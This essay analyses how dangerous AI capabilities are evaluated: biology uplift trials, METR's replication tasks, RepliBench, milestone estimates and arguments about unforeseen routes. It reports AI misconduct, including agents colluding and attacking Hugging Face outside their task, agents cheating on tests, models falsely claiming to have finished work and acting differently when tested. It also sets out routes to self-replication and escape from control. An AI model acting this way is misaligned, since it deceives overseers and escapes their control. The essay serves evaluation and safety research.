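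The estimate is for a single task, and building a weapon takes many. If the gains at three tasks simply multiplied, a ratio of 1.42 would become 2.9, and a ratio of 2.62 would become 18. Hong and colleagues' estimate for the three core tasks was only 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35, so the gains don't seem to have multiplied here, though they might in a longer project. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants didn't have to combine the tasks into one project.

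The result depends on the participants as well as the models. Two in five of the people with access to models never uploaded a picture for a model to examine, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Models often gave wrong answers about assembling DNA, and a novice may not have noticed. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so more use alone might not have helped, but a skilled user might have benefited more from the same models. Evaluators control elicitation when they test a model by itself, but this trial left it largely to 77 beginners. Their elicitation is realistic for an average user but probably weaker than a determined user's would be. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

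The models were also at least six months old when the paper was published. The trial began on 26 June 2025 with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and the paper is dated 18 February 2026, almost eight months later. Participants got GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends fixing the model version during a trial so that everyone receives the same treatment. Doing so would have made the result easier to interpret, but the models would have been even older at publication.

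According to Google DeepMind, developers cope with gaps between tests by acting when a model comes within a safety buffer of the threshold. They measure this buffer in months or in "effective compute" (roughly, training compute adjusted for better methods). The buffer helps only if progress during the gap is no faster than the developer assumed. A company running a trial like Hong's would wait eight weeks for the result, plus the time to recruit people and equip a laboratory, even if it learned it on the trial's last day.

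### Measuring a person and a model together

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends that uplift trials compare three conditions: people working with ordinary tools, the AI system working alone, and people working with the AI system. The AI-only condition would show whether people contribute anything or merely pass on what the model wrote. That condition suits written plans and computer attacks better than laboratory work, which a language model can't do without hands or equipment.

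Their main measure is

U = (performance of people with AI) ÷ (performance of people without it),

so U = 5 means that people do five times as well with the model. They value the ratio because it has no units and so allows comparison between tasks. However, the largest possible ratio depends on how well people do unaided. In Hong's trial, 55.3% of the people without models succeeded at growing cells, so even a perfect assistant couldn't have raised U above 1.8.

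The ratio is also unreliable at the other extreme. When nobody succeeds without help, U becomes infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign that the model has created a new ability and deserves the closest scrutiny. But if one person in 100 could do the task unaided, a control group of 76 would still contain no successes about 47% of the time. A single success in the group with the model's help would then make U infinite and wrongly suggest a new ability.

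Vaccaro and colleagues give more useful advice on negative results. A researcher who finds no significant difference shouldn't claim safety, because a small trial can easily miss a real effect. The researcher should instead decide in advance the smallest effect that would matter, then test whether the data rule it out. They give U = 5 as an example. Hong's trial would pass that test on its main outcome, where the interval's upper bound is 2.62, but the same data would be inconclusive if the smallest effect that mattered were a doubling.

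Gupta and colleagues fixed their definitions before running a study in which non-experts wrote attack plans with a model, without one, or without one on the first day and with one on the second. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. Plans written with a model's help sometimes earned expert-level ratings for their instructions, but the study confirmed a material gain only for radiological weapons. A single verdict on all four kinds of weapon would have hidden that difference. The study didn't test whether anyone could carry out the plans.

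Written tests and laboratory trials can give very different results. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026) cites a study in which non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, and compares this with Hong's trial, where there was no significant effect. Some of the contrast comes from reporting odds rather than probabilities. If 20% of people succeed unaided, multiplying the odds by 4.7 raises the success rate to 54%, or 2.7 times the original rate. The tasks, participants and models may also have differed. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) advises against directly comparing uplift estimates from written tests and laboratory trials.

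The same review recommends measuring five stages separately: finding information, planning experiments, solving problems, doing the physical work and recovering from failure. It also recommends reporting results separately for different kinds of user. Lone individuals mainly gain information, and their limited practical skill still holds them back. A state programme may improve by a smaller proportion because it starts from a higher level, but the improvement could matter more in absolute terms. Five stages and four kinds of user (individuals, organised groups, insiders and states) would make 20 combinations. Each result would be easier to interpret, but evaluators would again have many narrow questions instead of one broad one.

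These proposals help most with the wording, because fixed definitions of a novice, an attack and a material gain let people agree on what a result means. They help less with the ethical limits, since the tasks are still substitutes for the act. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest trusting a substitute only after it has predicted performance on similar tasks, for example by explaining more than 25% of the variation. A substitute could meet that standard and still leave nearly three-quarters of the variation unexplained. Nobody can check whether a substitute that predicts performance on safe tasks also predicts performance on the real one.

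One proposal for faster measurement is to estimate how uplift in past trials varied with models' benchmark scores, and use that relationship to forecast uplift for each new model. Evaluators would then run human trials as spot checks and when a forecast is alarming. This method needs comparable past trials, and there are few. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* calls trials in which experts work with a model the most relevant tests of biological risk, but says that only Anthropic runs them, that they aren't standardised and that outsiders can't replicate them. A model that recognises such a trial might also deliberately help less than it could.

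### Is a rough answer good enough?

Someone could still prefer the broad question despite these difficulties, because officials want to know whether a model helps people cause harm. A precise score on a set of virology questions doesn't measure that. A trial like Hong's comes closer, even with its wide margin of error.

Hong's results give this view some support. By mid-2025 the best models were outscoring experts on several biology benchmarks, and an official who saw only those scores might have expected a large effect in the laboratory. Specialists and experienced forecasters did expect one, predicting that 27% of participants with models would complete the core tasks, against 12% of those without. The trial was too small to measure the true effect precisely, but it made an effect that large look unlikely.

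A rough estimate is good enough if it lies far enough from the threshold at which the decision would change. If a developer has promised extra safeguards once a model multiplies novices' success at a typical task by five, an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 is precise enough. If the threshold is 1.5 instead, the interval extends far to both sides of it, so the developer can't tell whether the model has reached it. Halving the interval's width would take roughly four times as many participants, or about 600 people.

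*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which tried out its protocol on volunteers, concludes that uplift studies shouldn't aim for statistical power at all. It recommends describing in detail how an AI system changes what people do, because regulators don't currently face a single yes-or-no decision. Such detail is useful to people designing safeguards. Hong's records, for example, show that models were good at explaining how to grow cells but bad at explaining DNA assembly. But a tripwire requires a yes-or-no decision, and a description can't provide one unless someone has specified in advance which observations would trigger the safeguards.

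A narrow test can sometimes settle whether a model has a broad capability, if it meets the condition Barnett and Thiergart set for proxy tasks. The condition is harder to meet when a person is involved, because the person may supply what the model lacks. A model that can't assemble DNA might still give a trained biologist all the help they need. The test would have to cover a necessary skill that the model and its user lack even when working together, and only testing with users can show that they lack it.

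A narrow test is much quicker, however. A developer can run a set of questions on a new model the day training ends, but by the time it finishes a laboratory trial, it may have a newer model to release. In practice, it has to choose between a fairly relevant answer about an older model and a less relevant answer about the one it is about to release. To apply Hong's interval to a new model, the developer would have to assume how much more that model helps a novice, and the benchmark scores it would probably consult didn't predict the 2025 laboratory results.

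## What narrow task suites show and what they leave open

Narrow tests are quick to run, so evaluators have repeated them on successive generations of models. One of the longest records is for autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA), an AI agent's ability to gain resources, run copies of itself and adapt to obstacles without human help. AI agents failed most ARA-related tests in 2023, but by the summer of 2025 the best models succeeded more often than not on a later set.

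### METR's twelve tasks

For their 2023 pilot, Kinniment and colleagues built four agents, each a language model connected to a program that carries out the model's actions on a computer and sends back the results. Three used versions of GPT-4 and one used Anthropic's Claude 1.3. Each agent attempted each of the twelve tasks once. If a model refused on ethical grounds, a human supervisor replaced the refusal with a sentence in which the model agreed to continue, because the researchers were measuring ability.

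The researchers judged nine of the 48 runs complete and three partly complete. The nine successes came from four tasks, which were among the easiest: finding a password in a computer's files, making a phone call through an online service, listing the day's most-read BBC articles and looking up an election figure on Wikipedia. The best agent completed all four. No agent completed any of the other eight tasks, which included installing a small language model on a rented server and carrying out a social-engineering exercise against a consenting volunteer.

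Kinniment and colleagues chose the tasks by three rules:

- The tasks should be easier than ARA, so that a system capable of it would probably solve most or all of them.
- They should range from easy for the models of 2023 to nearly as hard as ARA itself.
- They should put a variety of obstacles in an agent's way.

Failure counts as evidence only because of the first rule. Without that rule, an agent might fail because the tasks were harder than replication or had little to do with it. Since "most or all" allows a capable system to miss a task or two, the inference depends on how many tasks the agent fails. The inference also depends on the researchers' judgement, because nobody in 2023 had a system capable of ARA to try the tasks on.

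The range of difficulty lets evaluators tell a weak agent from a better one. If every task had been as hard as the hardest two, all four agents would have scored zero.

When the tasks in a suite pose different obstacles, one missing skill is less likely to determine the whole result. These agents often failed to open accounts with online services. If all twelve tasks had begun with opening an account, an agent that couldn't do it would have failed all twelve for the same reason, and a new model that had learned to do it might have gone from failing every task to passing most of them. The researchers therefore supplied account details for most tasks. This left the agents with less to do, which made failure stronger evidence of inability but success weaker evidence of ability.

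A suite built on the first rule is useful only for a limited time. If the rule holds, an improving model will complete the tasks before it becomes capable of ARA, and evaluators will then need harder tasks.

Kinniment and colleagues concluded that their four agents were far from autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA), but that the evaluations were "not adequate to rule out" ARA in near-future agents. They would not rule it out for a next generation of models, trained with perhaps 100 times the effective compute, unless someone tested those models during training.

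Some of the failures explain this caution. One agent stopped looking for its login details after a single guess. Two others had to make their own software restart automatically but never switched on the service that would do it. Another issued a command that would have shut the agent down if its real software had been on that machine. Better prompts or more practice might fix such mistakes without a new model. The released version of GPT-4 also completed a few more tasks than a pre-release version, although OpenAI had fine-tuned it in between for helpfulness and harmlessness, not for anything resembling replication. And the researchers knew of no evidence that scores of this kind improve smoothly as models grow, so they couldn't extrapolate a trend from their results.

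METR's guidelines, published the following year, address part of this problem. They are meant to help evaluators estimate what a model could do with moderate elicitation effort, without first doing all of that work. But the estimate still applies to the model under test, not its successor.

### Success rates too low to observe

Each agent in the pilot had one attempt at each task. More attempts would give a better estimate of the success rate, but if a model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, evaluators would need a thousand attempts, on average, to see one success. That would be too expensive if each attempt took hours. Such a low rate still matters, because a deployed model may get far more than a thousand attempts.

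Phuong and colleagues proposed the milestone method for this problem in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). The method multiplies success rates measured separately at each step, so evaluators can estimate the overall success rate without first observing a complete success.

Suppose a task has three steps and the model passes each one 10% of the time, so it completes the task about once in a thousand tries. Evaluators who run 300 complete attempts have a 74% chance of seeing no successes. If they instead run 100 attempts at each step, they can expect about ten successes per step, which is enough for a rough estimate, and each attempt is shorter.

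Højmark and colleagues proved that splitting a task into necessary steps almost always makes the estimate less variable. But their experiment showed that the estimate is too low when the model can finish the task another way. More samples narrow the interval around the estimate but don't correct this error, so a developer who relies on it will think the model is less capable than it is.

If a model fails a step every time, the simple product is zero. Phuong and colleagues then used expert help. The model proposes several next actions, the evaluators sort them from most to least probable by the model's own estimate, and an expert picks the first that seems likely to make progress. Picking the i-th action multiplies the estimated chance of success by

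1 / (i(i + 1)),

which is 1/2 for the first action, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. Højmark and colleagues objected that even the first choice halves the estimate. A model whose first choice was right at all ten steps of a task would receive an estimate of 1 in 1,024. In their trials the expert method always gave estimates that were too low, and the estimates had little correlation with real success rates.

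Some of Phuong and colleagues' results were all failures. In one task with four milestones, two versions of Google's Gemini 1.0 failed all ten unaided runs at every milestone. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues recount that the reported upper bound on the chance of completing the task was below 1 in 2,700.

That bound applies to one complete attempt. If the true rate were 1 in 2,700, a thousand independent attempts would include at least one success about 31% of the time. Evaluators need far more evidence to make a claim about many attempts, and how much more depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues considered a four-step task and a system that can make a million attempts at single steps. They asked how many tests, all failed, would show with 97.5% confidence that the system's chance of ever finishing is at most 1 in 10,000. About 1,200 are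 enough if every failure sends the system back to the beginning, but about 16 million are needed if it keeps its progress.

Even those figures depend on the assumptions that every route includes the four steps and that the evaluators' prepared starting points resemble those an agent would reach by itself. An agent may find the next step harder than it would from tidy files if it did the earlier steps badly, or easier if it did them in its own way.

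### From under 5% to over 60%

The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, a suite of 20 evaluations, divides replication into components more systematically than METR's pilot did. The institute adapted fault tree analysis, an engineering method that starts from an unwanted event and works back to what would have to happen first. It arrived at four required capabilities:

- obtaining the model's own weights;
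- obtaining money or computing power;
- installing itself on new machines;
- keeping its access to those machines and avoiding a return to human control.

Kinniment and colleagues left escape from the developer out of their definition of ARA, but the institute included it. The institute's list has no separate entry for switching strategies when one fails, so RepliBench can test this ability only incidentally, during the longer exercises.

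The institute reasons that a model which can't do all of the component tasks probably can't replicate, at least by the means it considered.

In the first published results, the best of seven models scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, and on 9 when the institute counted only the hardest versions. The score was the chance of at least one success in ten attempts. A model that succeeds in only 7% of single attempts would score just above 50%, so a score at that level doesn't mean a model is reliable. The measure suits threats where a model can fail repeatedly without consequence, but it would overstate the danger if people would notice and stop the model after its first mistake.

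The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, tracked 11 of the 20 evaluations over a longer period. The best model in early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60%. The institute still judged models unlikely to replicate successfully in real-world conditions.

These findings are compatible, partly because the 60% is an average over components, and replication needs all of them. The models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and had more trouble installing themselves on new machines and keeping access. The table gives three invented models with the same average. Its last row multiplies the four rates, which assumes that each model gets one attempt at each stage and that the stages succeed or fail independently.

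| Stage | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtaining resources | 60% | 90% | 100% |
| Obtaining weights | 60% | 90% | 90% |
| Installing itself elsewhere | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| Keeping access | 60% | 10% | 0% |
| Average | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| All four in sequence | 13% | 4% | 0% |

An agent that can retry or work around a failed stage would do better than the last row shows. But in the real world it would also have to stay undetected throughout, and a failed attempt could alert someone.

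The tasks are also simpler than the real actions. The institute ran them in a closed environment and, where it could, replaced outside services such as payment processors with simulations. A model that can handle a simulated provider might fail with a real one that changes its website or investigates unusual customers.

Similar gaps appear in tasks unrelated to self-replication. *PRBench* (2026) tests whether agents can reproduce the results of physics papers. The best-scoring agent, running on GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 92% for following instructions and 78% for understanding the method, but 21% for data accuracy. No agent reproduced a paper from beginning to end. In several cases the agent had the right method and well-organised code, but a small mistake in a formula or numerical routine made the output wrong.

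An automatic scoring rule can hide such a gap. METR (2025) had an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet work on real software problems, and 38% of its solutions passed the tests the software's maintainers had written. Reviewers examined a subset by hand and found none that the maintainers could have used as it stood. The tests had mostly checked whether the core function worked. A success rate therefore means little until somebody has compared the scoring rule with what the harmful act requires. For a harmful program, working may be enough, so this result doesn't show that automatic tests always exaggerate danger.

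This makes the institute's two findings consistent, but doesn't establish that real-world replication was unlikely. That remained a judgement, since the institute had not tested the whole process in realistic conditions. The scores may also have been too low. The institute acknowledged that it may generally underestimate what models can do at their best. In its early runs of RepliBench, some models claimed to have finished tasks they had not begun, and others noticed that the environment was a simulation and refused to continue. In a separate check of more than 2,700 records of past tests, an automatic monitor found no model reasoning openly about underperforming on purpose, but a few models had noticed they were being tested and acted differently.

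Individual obstacles to replication can also disappear quickly, even if no developer works on replication. All the models failed RepliBench's identity check, which required them to produce convincing images, but the institute expected newer models to do much better because image generation had improved since it ran the test. The trends report covers only models from October 2025 or earlier, so its judgement about real-world success doesn't extend to 2026 models.

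### When models pass the whole suite

A suite is saturated when models score so high on it that it no longer separates safe from dangerous ability. A perfect score on a replication suite removes the reason to think the model can't replicate, without giving a reason to think it can. The UK AI Security Institute warned in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that a model with a perfect RepliBench score might still be unable to replicate and might never try to.

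A pass on a narrow suite is more worrying when fewer harmless models also pass. In an invented example, 5% of models can replicate themselves, and all of these pass the suite. If 10% of the other models also pass, a model that passes has about a 34% chance of being able to replicate. If 90% of the others pass, the chance is about 5.5%, barely above the original 5%. This is why the first model to pass a suite gives evaluators stronger evidence than the twentieth.

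A saturated suite no longer separates the strongest models from one another, but it is still useful for weaker ones. If a company releases a small model for phones and the model fails tests that the largest models pass, that failure is as informative as it would have been in 2023.

The results for each component also matter more than the total. If a model's success rate on one indispensable component stays near zero, the inability argument holds however high its average score rises, as with Model C in the table. The argument then depends on a handful of tasks, which need careful checking.

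*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes faults in CORE-Bench, a harmless test of whether agents can reproduce the computations behind scientific papers. Some tasks had errors or could be solved by shortcuts, but these faults were hard to find until agents approached the top score, because weaker agents seldom got far enough to run into them. The researchers examined 45 original tasks and 27 new candidates, using software to search the agents' records for signs of trouble and reading every failed task themselves. They ended up with 39 tasks.

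Shortcuts and broken tasks would both matter in a replication suite, because a shortcut lets a model pass without the skill and a broken task makes it fail despite having the skill. If the last failure in a nearly saturated suite comes from a broken task, the evaluator has no grounds left for arguing that the model can't replicate, and may not realise it. So the few failures that still support that argument are the ones to examine by hand.

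Evaluators can also use a pass to decide when to begin more expensive tests. The institute wants to develop tests of the whole replication process in realistic security environments, but says that the complexity of real systems makes this hard. Developers would need to start building such tests well before models pass the component suite. They can't tell from the suite how long they have, because nobody knows how far its hardest tasks are from real replication.

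### What a precise scope leaves out

A suite that covers its subject precisely may cover only part of the danger that its name suggests. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, define dangerous capability as a model's ability to help an adversary along a path from access to the model to a harmful outcome. Their adversary has a general scientific education but no expertise in the field, can question the model repeatedly through a commercial service, and has no laboratory. They measure three stages of the path:

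- how much hazardous knowledge the model reveals in multiple-choice questions;
- how well the service resists repeated attempts to talk it into helping;
- how usable the harmful content is when the model does comply, together with how often it doesn't.

The second stage measures safeguards as well as ability, so this definition differs from Shevlane and colleagues' definition, in which a model that always refuses can still have a dangerous capability.

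Because the scope is well defined, Jin and colleagues could put twelve commercial models through the same procedure on chemistry and biology questions and compare them stage by stage. Models with similar knowledge differed markedly in how well they resisted. Those that resisted well did not produce less usable content when they gave in. Over 41 months of releases, knowledge rose in every model family, but resistance improved in only some. A buyer who saw only a knowledge score would have missed most of these findings.

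The same scope excludes long-running autonomous behaviour, coordination between several AI systems, action in the physical world, and attacks on the tools and software around a model. Jin and colleagues also exclude harm that occurs after deployment. So a model could do well at all three stages and still be able to install itself on new machines, and the framework would not detect it. Someone who read the three scores as a summary of all the model's dangers would assume it lacked an ability that had not been tested.

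Adding subjects doesn't fix this. The framework is modular, so an evaluator can supply new questions and scoring rules for another field, and Jin and colleagues tried a small version for computer security on three models. But they state that the exclusions apply whatever subject the framework covers. A module on replication could test what a model knows about the subject and whether it would explain it to a stranger, but not whether the model would complete the task over several days without supervision.

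The scores are also limited because another language model assigns them. When three human experts rated a sample of the same material, the scoring model's ratings were 23.8 points higher than theirs for resistance and 18.4 points higher for harm, on 100-point scales. It put the answers in a broadly similar order to the experts, so Jin and colleagues use its scores to rank models, not to measure absolute risk. A regulator can use that ranking to judge which of two models seems more dangerous in a novice's hands, but would still need human experts to decide whether either has crossed a capability threshold.

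## Substitute skills and unforeseen routes

A model can fail every test in a replication suite and still replicate, if it gets there without the skills that the suite measures. This can happen in five ways:

- a skill that isn't on the list does the same job as one that is;
- a step that the list treats as necessary turns out not to be;
- a person or a tool supplies what the model lacks;
- several agents together do what none of them could do alone;
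- skills that seem too harmless to list add up to a harmful ability.

### Other ways to do the same step

An evaluator who wants to know whether a model can make money might test it on freelance programming jobs. *Personality Self-Replicators*, a March 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes other methods that AI agents have tried, including prediction markets, issuing cryptocurrency tokens and applying for ordinary jobs. It reports that many of these attempts fail and some succeed, but that real successes are hard to tell from hype. An agent could also ask for donations. A model that writes poor code might still raise enough money through one of these methods to pay for a server.

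The evaluator can add a test for each method, which makes the list longer, but a model may also pick up a missing skill while it works. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) points out that language models can learn from text in their context without further training. A model that narrowly fails every component test might therefore look safe and still reach the required level during a long task. Evaluators could allow for this by giving the model manuals and practice attempts before they score it, though each test would then take longer.

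### Steps that turn out to be unnecessary

By leaving weight theft out of its definition of ARA, METR avoided an error that more testing could not have corrected. If a list treats stealing the weights as a necessary step and a model fails every test of it, the evaluator will conclude that the model can't spread outside its developer's control. Even with accurate test results, that conclusion could be wrong, because a spy might already have stolen the weights. Kinniment and colleagues added that malicious people holding a leaked model could train it further, so it might also be more capable than the version the evaluator tested.

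The UK AI Security Institute made the opposite choice in RepliBench. Both choices can be right, because a model still on its developer's computers has to get its weights out, while a leaked model doesn't. An evaluator has to say which situation an inability argument covers before counting a failure to steal weights as evidence.

However, METR kept a related requirement that the system install its own weights on new machines. In 2023 that probably seemed to be part of what replication meant. *Personality Self-Replicators* describes agents that can skip this step. OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent program, sends its requests to a language model that a company hosts, and OpenClaw agents differ from one another only in a few text files of about 50 kilobytes. Such an agent replicates by copying those files to another machine and starting the program there. In the post's harmless example, a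 user tells her agent to copy itself to a rented server, and it does so while she sleeps.

The post estimates how much data each kind of replicator would have to transfer. The upload times below assume the same slow home connection for both.

| | Copying the weights | Copying only the agent's files |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | About 1 terabyte, for a model with 500 billion parameters | At most about 1 megabyte |
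| Upload at 10 megabits a second | About nine days | About a second |
| What the copy needs | Hardware that can run the model | A small server and continuing access to a hosted model |
| Outsiders who could cut it off | The server's host or a payment company | The same, and the model's provider |

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as deploying a complete working replica (the model's weights, its code and the environment it runs in) on other machines without human supervision. An agent that only calls a hosted model has no weights to copy, so it wouldn't count, however many copies of itself it made. METR's wording would exclude it too. Both definitions are broad, but each specifies a means as well as a result, and an item worded that way misses any other route to the same result.

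RepliBench handles this better because it scores obtaining the weights separately. According to the post, the institute had already considered agents that reach their model through a provider. For these agents, an evaluator can set the weights score aside and judge replication from the other scores, which a single overall score would not allow.

How much the two definitions miss depends on what the list is meant to prevent. The post's author expects agents of this kind to do harm much as computer viruses do, through scams, spam and wasted computing, and thinks they are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence. The author thinks a model that could copy its own weights and run them elsewhere would be advanced enough to make a takeover a real risk. A provider could also refuse to serve the lighter kind of agent, though the agent might then switch to another provider or an openly available model.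 Leaving out these lighter agents therefore matters little for now if the list is meant to prevent a catastrophe, but it matters more if the list is meant to prevent AI agents from spreading without anyone in charge, because the author expects the lighter kind to arrive first.

### Help from people and tools

One of METR's twelve tasks in 2023 was to count the dogs in a picture. The language models behind the agents worked only with text, so they would have failed the item "can see" on a list of capabilities. Kinniment and colleagues still expected a capable agent to succeed by finding image-recognition software or getting a person to count. No agent succeeded, but they scored the task by its result, so an agent that used either method would have received full credit.

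The software around a model can greatly affect how well it performs. In early tests on CyberSecEval 2, a set of security exercises, GPT-4 Turbo succeeded at 5% of the tasks of one type. Barnett and Thiergart report that after another team gave it better tools, it succeeded at 71% on a single attempt and at all of them with repeated attempts. GPT-4 Turbo is long out of date, but a company can still underestimate a model if it tests the model with one set of tools and sells it to customers who have better ones.

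People can also help an agent replicate. All the models in the first RepliBench results failed an identity check, but a person willing to use their own name and face for the agent would pass one immediately. *Personality Self-Replicators* notes that people might assist a replicating agent at any stage because it pays or persuades them, or because they think it is a good cause. It also mentions one developer who already wants to build and release such agents.

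An evaluator can include tools in the test fairly easily by letting the model use whatever its customers will have. Including people is much harder, because trials with human participants are slow and volunteers may not behave like an accomplice who shares the agent's aims. It may be more practical to assume that somebody will supply any skill that ordinary people have, and to base an inability argument only on skills that few people have. This shortens the list but makes the remaining tests harder to build.

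### Agents acting together

In July 2026 OpenAI was running tens of thousands of AI agents through a cybersecurity test when some of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR employees and a Redwood Research researcher spent six days at OpenAI examining the records, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend for production, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

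METR concluded that the group reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. Giving a lone agent more attempts would not have revealed this. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of finishing their task so that others could learn from the results. A lone agent gains nothing from such an experiment, because no other agent can use the results. Agents also passed on unfinished work. One gave its notes to a new agent with the same assignment and a much larger budget. That agent went on to direct hundreds of others. A test of how long one agent can keep working wouldn't measure how long a project can last when agents hand it on.

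Sharing progress can also make a group of agents much more likely to complete a task. In an invented example, a dangerous task has three steps, and an agent has a 1% chance of passing each one. An agent working alone, with one attempt at each step, has about a one-in-a-million chance of finishing. If 1,200 agents each try alone, the chance that at least one finishes is about 0.12%. But if every agent tries each step and they all continue from the first success, the group is almost certain to finish. Copies of one model tend to fail in similar ways, so a real group would gain less. Even so, an evaluator who tested one agent a few hundred times would probably see no complete success and would have no reason to expect one from the group.

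A test of a single agent also can't show how it responds when other agents ask for help. Of 533 agents that METR counted as active around the time of the attack, more than 90% soon joined in, although agents recognised that it was outside their assigned task. Willingness to join is a propensity, and most lists of dangerous capabilities leave out propensities. In a group, though, capability is hard to separate from propensity, because agents that won't cooperate can't pool their skills.

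METR was cautious about how much the coordination achieved. It would need further experiments to know how difficult the milestones were, and some of the cooperation may have distracted the agents more than it helped them. During the period investigated, the agents never found the general way to fool the test's scoring that most of them were looking for. The investigators also relied on AI agents for much of the reading, which may have made the group look more impressive than it was. These limits don't affect the experiments in which an agent sacrificed its own task, since those inherently require a group.

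Spera's proof about pairs of agents had already shown that such combinations are possible. The incident also shows that evaluators can't assume agents are isolated just because they were meant to be. A developer that relies on single-agent tests is assuming that its agents will work separately once customers use them, but OpenAI could not keep its agents separate even in its own test. A list therefore has to specify how many copies of a model each item covers and how freely they can communicate. Otherwise, its results apply only to one agent working alone.

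### Harmless skills that add up

Three of the four abilities in METR's definition of ARA are things a freelance programmer might do in an ordinary week: earn money, rent a server, and try another approach when the first fails. The fourth, installing and improving an AI system, is a normal job in the industry, and none of the four resembles designing a weapon. The steps for the OpenClaw agents are even more ordinary, because they only involve uploading small files and installing free software.

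A list of alarming skills would leave these out. Adding them would be awkward because customers pay for agents that can do such things, and a threshold that treated each one as dangerous would restrict almost every useful model. The danger arises when one system does all of them in order, unsupervised, to keep itself running. Shevlane and colleagues omitted generally useful skills such as browsing from their list but included self-proliferation, the capability these skills add up to. A narrow test for the same danger has to cover the ordinary skills in sequence, within one task.

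### Barnett and Thiergart's argument

An evaluator can add tests for each omission described so far, because somebody has now described it. In *Declare and Justify* and its companion paper, Barnett and Thiergart are concerned with routes that nobody has described. Their argument can be laid out as follows:

1. When a system fails the proxy tasks, developers infer that it can't do the dangerous thing.
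2. That inference is justified only if success at the proxy is necessary for the dangerous thing.
3. To know that it is necessary, evaluators must know every route open to the system.
4. An autonomous AI system may find routes that people do not.
5. Therefore evaluators can't currently justify the inference for autonomous systems.

The first premise describes current practice, and the second is a point of logic if failure is meant to prove inability.

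The third is too strong as it stands. Under the route rule, evaluators don't need to know every route if they know a requirement that all routes share. For example, every copy of an agent has to run on a computer, so a system that couldn't get any computing power couldn't replicate, whatever methods it knew. But evaluators can be wrong about which requirements are shared. Installing the weights seemed necessary for every route to replication until people began using agents that keep no weights of their own.

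Barnett and Thiergart give several reasons for the fourth premise, which concerns AI systems. Even internet text exposes a model to far more varied information than any person encounters. A model also trained on genetic data might identify biological threats that human specialists overlook. A system that can learn new skills by itself has no fixed set of abilities to list. Elicitation doesn't solve this, because evaluators need examples of a skill to train a model to display it, and there are no examples of a method that no human has discovered.

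There is now some evidence for this premise. METR reported in May 2026 that agents routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks, often in ways that "we believe humans would not consider", according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*. This is the evaluators' impression, and they don't seem to have tested it by giving people the same tasks and the same incentive to cheat. Some of the cheating was also flagrant, and people might think of such tricks but reject them out of shame. The difference hardly matters for a list of routes, because the list is incomplete whether an evaluator didn't think of a route or left it out because no sensible person would take it.

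### Why misuse is easier to test for

When the worry is that a person will misuse a model, Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators have a clear standard, which is to be better than attackers at finding dangerous uses. They don't need to discover everything the model could do, because attackers can't use an ability they can't bring out. Evaluators can also gain an advantage by testing a version of the model without its safety training, or by training it specifically for the dangerous task, while the public gets only a monitored service.

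States are the hardest attackers to match, partly because they keep their abilities secret. Barnett and Thiergart think skilled attackers have little reason to use a model less skilled than they are, unless it lets them automate attacks on a new scale. They claim only that evaluators could meet the standard in principle, and say that the 2024 evaluations did not meet it and very probably missed important routes.

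Evaluators lose their advantages over attackers if the weights leak, because attackers can then retrain the model just as the evaluators did. METR's definition of autonomous replication and adaptation allows for a leak, but Barnett and Thiergart's case for testing misuse depends on the weights staying secure. A developer that wants to rely on both has to show that its security is adequate and its tests are sound.

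The distinction between misuse and autonomy also weakens as agents improve. An attacker who uses a chatbot has to know what instructions to ask for, but one who uses an autonomous agent can give it a malicious goal and let it choose the method. The agent may choose a method that the attacker would never have found, so evaluators may miss it even if they are better at finding methods than any human attacker.

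### Can anyone refute an unknown route?

Barnett and Thiergart's argument invites the complaint that nobody can test a route that nobody has specified. If trials find nothing, a believer in hidden routes can always reply that the system hasn't found one yet, or that the trials were the wrong ones. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object in a similar spirit to a larger claim. They complain that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, doesn't contain the evidence that its title promises. (This is Matthew Barnett. Peter Barnett wrote with Thiergart at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares also work.)

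Barnett and Thiergart claim only that evaluators haven't ruled out a hidden route to catastrophe. The complaint would be fair if they claimed that a particular model has one. A developer can answer them by finding a requirement that all routes share and showing that the model can't meet it. Since the developer asserts that the model is safe, it seems reasonable to ask the developer to justify that, and Barnett and Thiergart want regulation to require it.

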